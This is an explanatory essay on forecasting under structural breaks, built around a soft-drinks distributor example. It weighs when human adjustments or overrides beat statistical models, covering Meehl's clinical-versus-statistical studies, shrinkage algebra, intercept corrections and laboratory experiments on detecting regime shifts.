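# When human judgment beats models during structural breaks, and how AI should defer

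## Structural breaks and the case for human override

Statistical models forecast sales, electricity demand, hospital admissions and unemployment by finding patterns in past data and extending them forward. People can usually change the resulting forecasts. In a review of the research in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, Feddersen (2024) notes that most organisations generate their sales forecasts automatically and then alter them by hand. A common view is that people should leave the model alone in normal times and overrule it when conditions change permanently.

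For example, a soft-drinks distributor might forecast weekly sales with a model trained on three ordinary years of data. The model predicts sales of 1,000 cases next week. On Thursday the planner hears that workers at the distributor's only supplier, a bottling plant, will strike from Monday. The planner also hears that the warehouse holds about 600 cases. The model has no input for strikes, and none happened in those three years, so its forecast stays at 1,000 until the planner changes it to 600.

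If the planner started from 1,000 and took off 400 for the missing stock, that was an adjustment, a change that a person makes to a model's forecast before anyone uses it. If the planner ignored the 1,000 and counted what was in the warehouse, that was an override, which replaces the model's forecast or decision with the person's own. In a deferral, an AI system hands a decision to a person instead of making it, under a rule that its designers wrote or trained into it. The fallback is whatever decides when the main model does not. It may be the planner, a second model, or a safe default such as repeating last week's order.

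### What changes in a structural break

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates the data, after which patterns learned from the past no longer hold. A small model of the distributor's sales shows the different things that can change:

$$y_t = \mu + \delta t + \beta x_t + e_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the number of cases sold in week $t$, $\mu$ is the base level, $\delta$ is the growth per week, $x_t$ is the discount in percentage points, $\beta$ is the number of extra cases sold per point of discount, and $e_t$ is the part of sales that the other terms don't explain. Fitting the model means estimating $\mu$, $\delta$ and $\beta$ from the three years of records, and any later use of it assumes that those values have not changed.

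In a sudden shift in level, which econometricians call a location shift, $\mu$ changes. For example, a supermarket chain drops the brand, and sales fall from about 1,000 cases a week to about 700 and stay there. In a change of trend, $\delta$ changes, as when growth of 2 cases a week turns into a decline of 3. A change of trend is much harder to see early on, because the forecast is only 20 cases too high after four weeks, compared with 260 after a year. The relation between variables can also change. Suppose a ten-point discount used to sell 300 extra cases and now sells 100, because a rival has begun to match every price cut. Then $\beta$ has fallen, and the forecasts are wrong only in weeks with a discount.

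A one-off outlier doesn't change any of these numbers. If a storm closes the roads, $e_t$ is very negative for one week, and the next week looks like any other. The old patterns still hold afterwards, so this is not a structural break. Castle and Clements, in *Robust approaches to forecasting*, likewise list one-off "impulses" and unanticipated location shifts as separate problems for a forecaster.

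How to classify the strike depends on what happens later. If the bottlers go back after two weeks and the shops restock, the strike caused a pair of outliers. If the shops permanently give the shelf space to a rival, it caused a shift in level. The sales figures for the first bad week are the same in both cases.

Shifts in level are the most worrying breaks. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, argue that structural breaks, especially location shifts, cause forecast failure, whereas a wrongly specified model rarely does so by itself. A model that omits a relevant variable can still get the average about right, so its errors fall on both sides. After a shift in level, every forecast misses on the same side, in the distributor's case by about 300 cases a week, until someone re-estimates the model. A model's crudeness alone is therefore not a good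 reason for a planner to overrule it.

### Known events and unannounced changes

An announced strike and a rival's unannounced price cut can reduce sales by the same amount, but people have a much better chance of improving a model's forecast for the strike because they know about it in advance.

A known event is one that people know has happened or is coming, but that the model has no input for. Planners may have an advantage here because they know about the event in advance and can lower the forecast before the first weak week of sales. Models often lack such inputs. De Baets and Harvey (2018), in *Forecasting from time series subject to sporadic perturbations*, say that the statistical forecasts people get in practice are often crude and ignore sporadic disturbances.

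The planner's advantage comes from having information the model lacks, but someone can add that information to the model. Once the model includes the promotion calendar, a planner who still adds 300 cases for every promotion counts the same promotion twice, an error that Feddersen lists as double counting. *Incorporating external factors into time series forecasts* (De Baets and Harvey, 2023) describes techniques that analysts can now use to build external events into a statistical forecast. It also reviews how people judge the effects of such events and concludes that their judgment is generally flawed and inconsistent. A planner can be certain that a strike begins on Monday and still have very little idea whether the company will lose 150 cases or 500.

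An unannounced change shows only in the incoming data, so the planner has no head start on the model. The planner's one remaining possible advantage is recognizing the change sooner, perhaps after two bad weeks when a model would need ten to adjust. That depends on reading noisy data well, and there is some reason to doubt that people do, since they tend to find patterns in random fluctuations and project them forward.

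There is also a better alternative to the planner than a model frozen in its old estimates. In *Seeing into the Future*, Hendry develops forecasting devices that avoid systematic failure after a location shift. One relevant technique is differencing, which means modelling the change since the last period instead of the level. The crudest version forecasts that next week will equal this week. When sales drop from 1,000 to 700 and stay there, that forecast misses by 300 once and is then accurate again. After a one-week outlier, however, it misses twice, on the way down and again on the way back up. But it needs no human insight, so the case for falling back on a person needs some evidence that the person does better than this.

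### Meehl's comparison and the broken leg

The argument about whether experts or formulas predict better is much older than modern AI. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gave it its lasting form in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He asked whether a rule based on past rates or a professional's informal judgment predicts better when there is a fixed body of data about a person and a small set of possible outcomes, such as whether a parolee will reoffend or an applicant will do well at law school. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) stresses these narrow conditions. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

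According to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one counts, and in all but one the statistical predictions were about as good as the clinicians' or better. Meehl cautioned that nearly all the studies concerned success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis, that little was known about the clinicians' skill, and that some of the formulas had been fitted to the same people whose outcomes they were then used to predict.

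The same book contains the best-known argument for the other side. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will correctly put the chance near zero, however good the formula's record is. After this example, a rare and decisive fact that a person knows but the model lacks, such as the bottlers' strike, came to be called a broken-leg cue.

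People who cite Meehl's broken-leg example to defend their own judgment tend to leave out his answer to clinicians who say that a case is different, which was to count how often they are right when they say so and to ignore them if the actuarial table still does better. People see decisive exceptions far more often than they occur. In an invented example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90 of 100 Fridays, so a formula that always predicts attendance is right 90 times. A broken leg, or something equally decisive, explains 2 of the 10 absences. A colleague who departs from the formula on just those 2 Fridays is right 92 times. A second colleague catches the same 2 but also departs from the formula on ten ordinary Fridays, because it is raining or the professor looks tired. That colleague gets perhaps 1 of those ten right by luck and the other 9 wrong, and so is right only 84 times.

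One of Meehl's studies, Melton's, comes close to a direct test of adjustment. As Pollock extracts it, fourteen counsellors predicted the first-year grades of 543 college freshmen after interviewing each for 45 minutes to an hour. A two-variable equation, using high school rank and a test score, had a significantly smaller average error. Eleven counsellors were less accurate than the equation, and three were more accurate, but not significantly. When counsellors knew the equation's prediction before making their own, they tended to be less accurate than the equation alone, though this result was only borderline significant. The counsellors were graduate students, so the study provides little evidence about experienced experts. In Sarbin's study of 162 freshmen, most of the counsellors held doctorates, and they had an interview and a thick file on each student, while a clerk used a two-variable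 equation. The counsellors and the clerk did not differ significantly, so the extra information apparently didn't help.

Later comparisons gave similar results. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in 6–16%. The experts did relatively worse when the data included a clinical interview. This counts against the broken-leg defence, because an interview is where one would expect an expert to learn of a broken leg. Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered 48 predictions in a second meta-analysis in 2006. According to Recht, 52% of these favoured the statistical method, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the clinician.

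Recht thinks the result is close to true by definition, and the reasoning rests on an assumption that matters for structural breaks. Among people with the same data $x$, let $q_x$ be the share for whom the outcome occurs. The Brier score of a probability forecast $p$ is its squared distance from what happened, $(p - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and the forecast that minimises the group's average score is $p = q_x$. So if we judge forecasts by averages, the best possible predictor is a table of these rates, and past rates are a good estimate of them.

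That last step holds only while the future resembles the past. If a break moves the true rate to $q'_x$ and the table still gives $q_x$, the average penalty rises by $(q_x - q'_x)^2$. In the professor's case, the table gives 0.9 and the true chance is near zero, so the extra penalty is about 0.81 on a scale where the worst possible score is 1. Such changes often happen more slowly. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems to keep them from becoming outdated, while medical risk scores may go unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years.

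The algebra shows that the old rate is a bad forecast once the table is wrong, but not that a person's guess is any closer to the new rate. Recht thinks the clinician and the actuary are both stuck if outcomes are completely different from past experience. Seventy years of comparisons between experts and formulas leave it mostly open whether people do better during breaks, because the comparisons come largely from settings where the past was a fair guide. They still give good reason to be suspicious of anyone who claims an exception.

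### The claim under test

Testing the common view requires a measure of error. Sales forecasters usually use the mean absolute percentage error, which divides the size of each miss by actual sales and averages the results. Suppose the distributor sold 1,000 cases in the week before the strike and 500 in the first week of it. The model forecast 960 and 1,000. The planner lowered the first forecast to 900 on a hunch and the second to 600 because of the strike.

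- Model: (40/1,000 + 500/500) ÷ 2 = (4% + 100%) ÷ 2 = 52%
- Planner: (100/1,000 + 100/500) ÷ 2 = (10% + 20%) ÷ 2 = 15%

The planner looks far better on average only because of the break week. In the ordinary week, the planner's hunch more than doubled the error. The measure also exaggerates the planner's advantage because it divides the error by actual sales. When sales collapse, a forecast that is too high can be wrong by several hundred per cent, while one that is too low can never be wrong by more than 100%. Averaging ordinary and break weeks together can hide the difference between them, so they need separate scores.

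The common view can then be stated as a testable claim that, for the same forecasts made on the same date, human adjustments and overrides increase average error in ordinary periods and reduce it after a structural break. The first part is false if people also improve ordinary forecasts, which is quite possible because promotions and supply problems are part of ordinary business. The second part is false if people's changes make forecasts worse after breaks. It matters much less in practice if people beat only a model that nobody has updated and do no better than a simple fallback like last week's sales. The results may well differ between known events and unannounced changes, so the two need separate tests.

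If the claim that human judgment beats models during structural breaks is to guide decisions, it must also be tested on breaks that planners identify at the time. The score must include every week in which the planner thought there was a break and was wrong. Picking out the break weeks a year later, when everybody knows which they were, makes the test much easier.

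## When overriding a model should pay, in theory

A bad enough guess about the size of a known event adds more error to a forecast than ignoring the event, so even a planner with inside knowledge should sometimes leave the forecast unchanged. Simple algebra shows when to adjust it and by how much.

### How far to adjust

Suppose the distributor's model has no input for promotions, and the planner expects next week's promotion to add 300 cases. Call the true effect $\theta$ and the planner's estimate $s = \theta + u$, where $u$ is the planner's error. Across all the events that lead the planner to change a forecast, let the effects have mean zero and variance $B$. Let the errors have mean zero and variance $N$, and let them be unrelated to the effects. If the planner adds only a fraction $w$ of the estimate to the model's forecast, the event contributes an expected squared error of

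$$E(\theta - ws)^2 = (1-w)^2B + w^2N$$

The first term comes from the part of the effect that the planner leaves out, and the second from the part of the planner's error that gets into the forecast. The sum is smallest when

$$w = \frac{B}{B+N}$$

If the effects have a standard deviation of 100 cases and the errors one of 200, the best fraction is 10,000/50,000, or 0.2, so a planner who estimates an effect of 300 cases should add 60. Effects of 300 would be very rare, so the estimate probably reflects a modest effect and a large error. If the effects have a standard deviation of 300, with the same errors, the fraction is 90,000/130,000, or about 0.69, and the planner should add about 208.

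The table gives the typical error (root mean squared, in cases) that the event causes in each situation when the planner's errors have a standard deviation of 200.

| Standard deviation of true effects | No adjustment | Whole estimate | Best fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 89 |
| 300 | 300 | 200 | 166 |

On average, adding the whole estimate improves the forecast only if $N$ is smaller than $B$, but adding any positive fraction below $2B/(B+N)$ improves it. When effects have a standard deviation of 100, the planner can therefore improve the forecast by adding any amount less than 120 of the 300 cases.

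This implies that large adjustments for real events should improve forecasts and small tweaks should not. Strikes, lost customers and big promotions change sales by hundreds of cases, so $B$ is large relative to $N$ and the planner should keep most of the estimate. When a planner takes off 30 cases because the last two weeks felt slow, there is usually hardly any real effect to find, and the adjustment mostly adds the planner's own error. Only company records can show whether planners follow the formula. Within one class of events, though, the planner should keep the same fraction of every estimate, whatever its size, so one who expects 600 extra cases should give up twice as many as one who expects 300.

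Promotions nearly always raise sales, so it is wrong to assume that their effects average zero. If past promotions added 250 cases on average and the new estimate is 300, the planner should start from 250 and move a fraction of the way towards 300. A fraction of 0.2 gives 250 + 0.2 × 50 = 260 cases. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, recommend a similar procedure. The expert picks a reference class of similar past cases, finds its average and spread, and only then makes an intuitive estimate. The expert then moves that estimate towards the class average, and moves it further when outcomes are less predictable.

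Kahneman and Tversky thought that neglecting the record of similar cases was perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction. In their example of the usual mistake, an editor finds a manuscript more impressive than 95% of comparable novels and so predicts sales in the top 5%, while admitting that book sales are very hard to predict. They also warned that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure.

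A reference class can sometimes replace the planner's estimate altogether. Lin and Eck (2020), in *Minimizing post-shock forecasting error through aggregation of outside information*, consider a series that has just suffered a shock whose effect nobody has yet seen. They average the effects of similar shocks on other series and add that average to the model's forecast. In the simplest version of their model, where all the shocks come from one distribution with mean $\mu_\alpha$, the adjustment lowers expected squared error by

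$$\mu_\alpha^2 - \mathrm{Var}(\hat\alpha)$$

where $\hat\alpha$ is the average of the past effects. The adjustment pays if this is positive.

Suppose that strikes at suppliers cut a distributor's weekly sales by 400 cases on average, with a standard deviation of 150, and that records exist for five of them. The variance of the average is 150²/5 = 4,500, far less than 400² = 160,000. Subtracting the average drop from the model's forecast reduces the typical miss during a strike from about 427 cases to about 164. The planner has to know that a strike is coming and which past strikes resemble it, but doesn't have to guess how far sales will fall. Lin and Eck also tried the method on ConocoPhillips shares after a large shock on 9 March 2020, and their adjusted forecasts were much better than the unadjusted one. That is a single case, and the method depends on someone choosing suitable comparisons.

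### How often an alarm is right

When a change is unannounced, the planner also has to decide whether it has happened. Suppose that 1% of weeks contain a break, and that the planner spots 80% of these breaks but also sees one in 5% of normal weeks. Out of 10,000 weeks, 100 contain a break, and the planner catches 80. The other 9,900 produce 495 false alarms. If the planner overrides the model every time they see a break, only 80 of the 575 overrides, or about 14%, are justified.

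Such a planner can still come out ahead if the justified overrides save enough. Let $p$ be the share of weeks with a break, $h$ the share of breaks that the planner spots and $f$ the false-alarm rate in normal weeks. If a correct override saves $G$ on average and a wrong one costs $C$, overriding pays when

$$\frac{G}{C} > \frac{(1-p)f}{ph} = \frac{0.99 \times 0.05}{0.01 \times 0.80} \approx 6.2$$

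Spotting more breaks hardly lowers the required ratio, which would still be about 5 if the planner caught every one. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% lowers it to about 1.2. This difference illustrates Meehl's complaint about people who see too many broken legs.

Whether a ratio of 6.2 is realistic depends mostly on how long the model would have stayed wrong. Suppose a chain drops the brand and average weekly sales fall from 1,000 cases to 700. Overriding the forecast to 700 removes about 300 cases of error per week, while the same override in a normal week adds about 300. Over a single week the ratio is about 1, which is far too low. If the model would have kept forecasting 1,000 for ten weeks, and the planner would have noticed a false alarm after one, the ratio is about 10 and overriding is worthwhile. If someone would have repaired the model after two weeks, the ratio is only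 about 2, which is still too low.

The planner could also respond to a doubtful alarm with a smaller change. A 14% chance of a 300-case fall is an expected fall of about 42 cases, so cutting the forecast by 42 minimises the expected squared error. Cutting it to 700 makes sense under that measure only if the planner is nearly certain of the fall.

Known events largely escape this problem, because there is little risk of a false alarm about a strike that the bottlers' union has announced.

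### Why shifts in the mean cause the large failures

A change in how variables relate to one another makes forecasts less precise, but it causes a long run of errors in one direction only if it also moves the long-run mean. The distributor's discounts, for example, now sell 100 extra cases instead of 300. With a discount in one week out of five, average sales fall by 40 cases a week, and the forecasts are too high on average. If customers make up for this by buying 50 more cases in each of the other four weeks, the model is just as wrong about discounts, but it overpredicts by 200 once and underpredicts by 50 four times, so its errors cancel.

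Many standard forecasting models make things worse after such a move, because they assume that a series returns to its old mean. Econometricians call them equilibrium-correction models. A simple one for the distributor is

$$\hat y_{t+1} = 1{,}000 + 0.5\,(y_t - 1{,}000)$$

This is sensible in ordinary times, when a week of 900 cases was probably a bad week and sales will probably recover. After the chain drops the brand and sales settle around 700, the model forecasts 850 every week, predicting a recovery of 150 cases that never happens. Hendry (2005) describes the general pattern, in which forecasts tend to move in the opposite direction to the data after the equilibrium shifts.

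Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, estimated a model of British wages, prices and unemployment on data up to 1979 and used it to forecast up to early 1993. The recession of 1979–81 and the change in economic policy under Margaret Thatcher may have altered the long-run relation between the three variables. The model that included the old relation overpredicted quarterly earnings growth by about 0.8 percentage points on average, when actual growth averaged about 2%. Its bias was roughly double that of models that ignored the relation, even though the relation had clearly improved the fit to the earlier data.

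### Repairs that need no insight

The simplest repair, called an intercept correction, is to add the latest forecast error to the next forecast. If the model above predicted 850 and the distributor sold 700, the error is −150, and the next forecast becomes 850 − 150 = 700. Clements and Hendry prove that this removes the bias if the shift was a one-off change in the model's constant and happened before the forecast. But the latest error also contains that week's random noise, which the correction adds to the next forecast.

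Let $d$ be the bias that the shift causes and $\sigma^2$ the variance of ordinary weekly noise. For next week's forecast, the expected squared errors are

$$\text{uncorrected: } d^2 + \sigma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{corrected: } \sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

where $k$ is the number of post-break errors that go into the correction. With a single error, the variance doubles, and the correction pays only if the bias is larger than the ordinary noise. For a bias of 300 and noise with a standard deviation of 50, the typical miss falls from 304 cases to 71 after one post-break week, and to 56 after four.

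The term $\sigma^2/k$ has the same role as the planner's $N$, since both measure the error in an estimate of the size of the change. In the first example, the planner's errors had a standard deviation of 200. The correction's errors have a standard deviation of 50 after one post-break week and 25 after four. Before the first post-break week, there is no data from which to estimate the correction.

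Differencing and short estimation windows are similar repairs. In a model with only a constant level, differencing and an intercept correction with the latest error both forecast last week's sales. A short window re-estimates the level from only the last few weeks. The next table applies these repairs to an invented series. Sales in the three weeks before the break were 980, 1,020 and 1,000. The planner heard in advance that the chain would drop the brand, guessed that sales would fall by 200 cases, and keeps forecasting 800. The last four columns give the size of each miss.

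| Week after break | Sales | Model left at 1,000 | Last week's sales | Average of last three weeks | Planner at 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 280 | 280 | 280 | 80 |
| 2 | 670 | 330 | 50 | 243 | 130 |
| 3 | 730 | 270 | 60 | 67 | 70 |
| 4 | 690 | 310 | 40 | 17 | 110 |
| 5 | 710 | 290 | 20 | 13 | 90 |
| 6 | 680 | 320 | 30 | 30 | 120 |

In week 1 the planner is much more accurate than the other forecasts, because they use only sales from before the break. From week 2, repeating last week's sales is more accurate than the planner. The three-week average adjusts more slowly but is slightly more accurate by the end, because it smooths out the noise. A sensible planner would revise the guess of 800 after the first week, but would need information beyond the sales figures to do better than the repairs, which already use them.

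The repairs treat a lasting shift and a one-off outlier alike, but a planner who knows that the chain has cancelled its contract, or that a storm closed the roads, can tell them apart after one bad week. The planner's advantage lasts longer if the distributor has to order further ahead. With a four-week lead time, the orders for weeks 1 to 4 go out before anyone has seen any post-break data. Hendry points out that no known method can protect a forecast against a shift that happens after the forecast is made. In *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting*, Armstrong and Collopy (1998) reviewed 47 studies and concluded that judgment may be useful mainly when it brings knowledge of recent or pending changes, because the data already reflect most older ones.

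Corrections give more mixed results on real data. In the British wage example, forecasts of earnings three years ahead were about 9% too high on average. Adding the latest error to every forecast cut this bias to about 3% but raised the spread of the errors from about 4% to 12%, so the typical error grew. Adding the average of the last four errors instead brought the typical error slightly below the uncorrected model's. The gains were clearer at short horizons, where the corrected model beat a differenced one by about 20% in squared error.

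Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, tested a quicker way to correct forecasts on British consumer prices from 2021 to 2024, when the Bank of England made large errors. Their procedure starts with a trend line for the price level. After one large error, it corrects that month and leaves the trend unchanged. If the next error is also large and in the same direction, it tests whether a shift in level or a new trend explains both. In simulations, when the change in trend was at least four times the noise, the first error alone was statistically significant more than 90% of the time. Smaller changes, of at least twice the noise, took two periods to detect.

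The procedure found four breaks in the price series. Its forecasts from spring 2022 tracked prices for the next 16 months with a typical error of about 0.5%, and they captured much of the later fall in inflation. This is good evidence that a few observations can be enough. But Castle and colleagues ran the exercise when they already knew that inflation had surged, and they had to assume a shape for each new trend. Each break also began with a large error, as the theory implies it must.

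Economists made corrections like these by hand for decades. Critics called them "con adjustments", and according to Castle and colleagues, Hendry once challenged a forecaster at the US Federal Reserve for using them, then later worked out why they helped. This history makes it harder to compare people with models, because when an economist improves a forecast by lowering it after the last one was too high, the gain may come entirely from arithmetic that a computer could do. The simple fallback that people have to beat should therefore include an intercept correction, perhaps one that automatic alarms switch on.

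### Can anyone know these numbers?

This algebra is hard to apply because planners don't know $N$ or how often breaks happen. For routine events, though, a company can measure $N$ by having planners write down each estimate before the event and later comparing it with the gap between actual sales and the model's forecast. If the company fits a straight line to those gaps against the estimates, the slope estimates $B/(B+N)$. Lin and Eck suggest a similar check for shocks, in which they set one past shock aside, predict its effect from the others, see whether the adjustment would have helped, and repeat this for each shock in the collection.

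Without such records, using half of the planner's adjustment is a reasonable start. This beats both ignoring the adjustment and using all of it whenever $B/N$ lies between 1/3 and 3. Armstrong and Collopy likewise recommend equal weights as the benchmark for combining forecasts, especially for unstable series. They want companies that use other weights to fix them in advance from research, not from the opinions of the experts involved. They cite a study in which US state governments with formal rules for combining revenue forecasts were more accurate than states that weighted them subjectively. Half is still too much if the planner forecasts poorly. With effects of 100 cases and errors of 200, it gives a typical miss of 112, compared with 100 for no adjustment.

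The break rate is much harder to estimate. If breaks occur in 1% of weeks, a company with three years of records has about a one in five chance of having seen none. But it can measure its planners' false-alarm rate much better, because ordinary weeks are plentiful, and then work out how common breaks would have to be for overriding to help on average. With the hit and false-alarm rates above, and if a right override gains as much as a wrong one loses, breaks would have to occur in about 6% of weeks, or three times a year. A manager can rule out a rate that high without knowing whether the true rate is 0.5% or 2%.

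The objection is strongest for events without precedent. Kahneman and Tversky accept that some forecasts have hardly any comparable cases, so experts must rely on what they know of the case itself. Planners' records on promotions are weak evidence of how well they would judge a pandemic. The true effects would vary far more than those of promotions, which raises $B$ and favours large adjustments, but the planners' errors would grow too. The best fraction depends only on the ratio of the two, and algebra can't show which grows faster.

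## Laboratory experiments on how people respond to change

In laboratory experiments, researchers create the break themselves, so they know when it happened, how large it was and what the best possible forecast would have been. They can therefore measure things a company mostly has to guess, such as how long people take to notice a change and how often they see one that never happened.

### Unannounced changes

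O'Connor, Remus and Griggs (1993), in *Judgemental forecasting in times of change*, tested the common view by having MBA and PhD students forecast ten artificial series, which contained five kinds of sudden change and two levels of noise. They compared the students' forecasts with those of simple statistical methods such as exponential smoothing, which moves the last forecast a fixed fraction of the way towards what actually happened. With a fraction of 0.3, a distributor that forecast 1,000 cases and sold 700 would forecast 910 for the next week, and 847 for the week after if sales stayed at 700.

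The students did significantly worse than the statistical methods, both in the period when the change occurred and in the stable period after it. According to Feddersen, they were slower than exponential smoothing to detect the new level. They also kept changing their forecasts in response to random fluctuations, especially in the noisier series.

The students reacted too slowly to real changes and too readily when nothing had changed. Massey and Wu (2005) proposed an explanation for both errors in *Detecting Regime Shifts* and tested it with a game. A computer draws balls from an urn that holds mostly red ones. Before any draw, it may switch permanently to an urn that holds mostly blue ones. The players see only the balls, but they know what is in each urn and how likely a switch is, so they have enough information to calculate the probability that it has happened.

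Suppose that the first two balls are both blue. The table works out that chance for two versions of the game.

| | Noisy signals, stable system | Precise signals, unstable system |
|---|---|---|
| Blue balls in the first and second urn | 40% and 60% | 10% and 90% |
| Chance of a switch before each draw | 5% | 20% |
| Switch before the first ball, then two blues | 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0180 | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.1620 |
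| Blue, switch, blue | 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.0114 | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.0144 |
| No switch, two blues | 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.1444 | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.0064 |
| Chance that the urn has switched | 17% | 96% |

Two blue balls look like a switch in either version of the game. A player who judges by the balls alone and says 50% both times is far too quick to see a change in the first version and far too slow in the second. Massey and Wu call this system neglect. People respond mainly to the latest signals and pay too little attention to the system that produces them, meaning how noisy the signals are and how often things change. They therefore tend to overreact in stable settings with noisy signals and underreact in unstable settings with clear ones.

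Massey and Wu ran three experiments at the University of Chicago. In the first, 40 people played twelve versions of the game and estimated the chance of a switch after every ball. They underreacted in eleven of the twelve, so the evidence for system neglect comes from which versions had the largest shortfalls. In the version with the clearest signals and most frequent switches, a blue ball should typically have raised their estimate by 23 percentage points, but they raised it by only 12. In the noisiest and most stable version, they raised it by 2 points instead of 6. For the second experiment, Massey and Wu picked sequences for which the right answer was close to 40%, 50% or 60% regardless of the system. The 32 students still tended to answer too high in the noisy, stable versions and too low in the clear, unstable ones.

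The third experiment most closely resembles a planner's decision to abandon a model. Fifty students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned 9 cents for each correct answer. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 69% for the best strategy, and changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have. A player should start predicting blue once the chance that the next ball comes from the blue urn passes 50%. The students switched to blue when that chance averaged 11% in the noisiest and most stable version, but waited until it was 90% in the clearest and least stable version.

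Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, found the same pattern in a task that looks much more like sales forecasting. Each period brought a temporary shock with standard deviation $n$, which vanished afterwards, and in some series also a permanent shock with standard deviation $c$, which moved the level for good. The best forecast for such a series is exponential smoothing with the fraction

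$$\alpha^* = \frac{2}{1+\sqrt{1+4/W}}, \qquad W = \frac{c^2}{n^2}$$

If the level never moves, the best fraction is 0, so forecasters should ignore the latest error. If permanent shocks are four times the size of temporary ones, $W$ is 16 and the best fraction is 0.94, so the forecast should move almost all the way to the latest figure. The original experiment had 43 students in each condition. Katok, Hyndman and colleagues (2023), in *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*, repeated both conditions with 135 students in Dallas and 139 in Michigan.

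| | Best fraction | Original students | Dallas | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level never moves | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Level moves a lot | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The students did respond to the difference between the two settings, but not nearly enough. The cost was unequal. In the long run, a forecaster who smooths with a fraction $\alpha$ has an expected squared error of

$$n^2 + \frac{\alpha^2 n^2 + c^2}{\alpha(2-\alpha)}$$

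With $n = 10$, using 0.39 in the stable series gives a typical error of about 11.1, which is 11% worse than the achievable 10. Using 0.70 in the unstable series gives 43.7, only 3% worse than 42.4. This calculation simplifies what the students did, because their forecasts in the stable series also drifted back towards a fixed level, but Kremer and colleagues also report a larger loss in stable settings.

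These results support the common view that people should leave a good model alone in ordinary times, but they give very little support to its other half, that people should step in when conditions change. In the unstable series, the students would easily have beaten a forecast that never changed, but smoothing with the right fraction still beat them.

In Massey and Wu's first experiment, the version of the game changed after every ten balls, so participants had little chance to learn any one version. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025) tested whether practice would help. Each of 240 students played a single version for twenty rounds and was told after each round when the switch had come. The students earned 14.7% less than they would have with perfect reasoning. Only 55% improved over the rounds, which is not distinguishable from chance. System neglect shrank a little but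 was still clear in the last four rounds.

The students learned little, and mostly in the games with clear signals. Li and colleagues attribute this to how well the lesson of one round holds in the next. In one game with clear signals and rare switches, the rule that would have earned the most in a sample round also earned an average of 76 cents out of a possible 80 in the other rounds. In a noisier game, the best rule for one round produced results in the others ranging from a loss of 64 cents to a gain of 77. A planner who sees one or two breaks in a noisy market is in a worse position than the students in that noisier game, who had twenty rounds to learn from.

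There is some dispute about whether "neglect" is the right word. Reviewers of *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, a brain-imaging study of 30 people playing the same kind of game, pointed out that other explanations would fit the data. Players might, for example, drift towards the average of all the settings they meet. That can't fully explain the pattern, because the students of Li and colleagues showed it too, and they met only one setting each. People may also find conditional probabilities hard. The pattern of errors matters more than its cause to someone deciding whether to trust a planner's alarm.

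Overreaction also appears in a different kind of task. In *Overreaction and Working Memory*, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues report a large randomised experiment in which people forecast series whose underlying process never changed. Participants overreacted to the most recent figure, most strongly when the effect of past values faded quickly and when they had to forecast further ahead.

Most of these participants were students, and the series were artificial. This is less of a weakness for unannounced changes, because a planner who has heard nothing about a change has only the figures to go on, like the students. For the weakness to matter much, professionals would have to be much better at telling a change from noise, and the results on practice give little reason to expect that.

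The frequency of breaks is a more serious difference. In these games, a switch came before 2% to 20% of draws, and the players knew the rate. A distributor's weekly sales may be noisier than most of the games and break less often, and those are the conditions in which people see too many changes. Once a crisis has plainly begun and the figures are moving fast, system neglect predicts the opposite, that people will change their forecasts too little. Urn experiments can't show how large either error is in a real company.

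One older study does favour people. In *On Knowing When to Switch from Quantitative to Judgemental Forecasts*, Sanders and Ritzman (1991) used real business series and reported that judgment was better than quantitative methods at estimating the size, start and length of temporary changes, but worse when nothing changed. A simple rule for switching between the two significantly reduced the error. However, temporary changes differ from structural breaks, and people who work with real series may know why sales are about to move.

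### Known events

The clearest laboratory success for human judgment comes from *Judgmental forecasting with time series and causal information* (Lim and O'Connor, 1996). People forecast soft drink sales at Bondi Beach in Sydney from past sales, then revised their forecasts using a statistical forecast, the temperature or both. The revised forecasts were more accurate than the best statistical models when temperature was a highly reliable guide to sales, but revising did not significantly improve accuracy when temperature was a poor guide.

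The participants could have done even better, but they stayed too close to their first forecasts and did not learn to adjust them more. They also preferred the statistical forecast to the temperature as a source of help. The statistical models did not include temperature, though an analyst could easily have added it.

People cope much worse when the link between the information and the outcome is complicated. Feddersen describes a 1994 experiment by Harvey and colleagues in which participants forecast the number of passengers and the number of criminals on a train. Both numbers rose and fell in waves. Participants forecast each number fairly well from its own history, but they were much less accurate when they had to infer the number of passengers from the number of criminals, because the two waves differed in height and timing.

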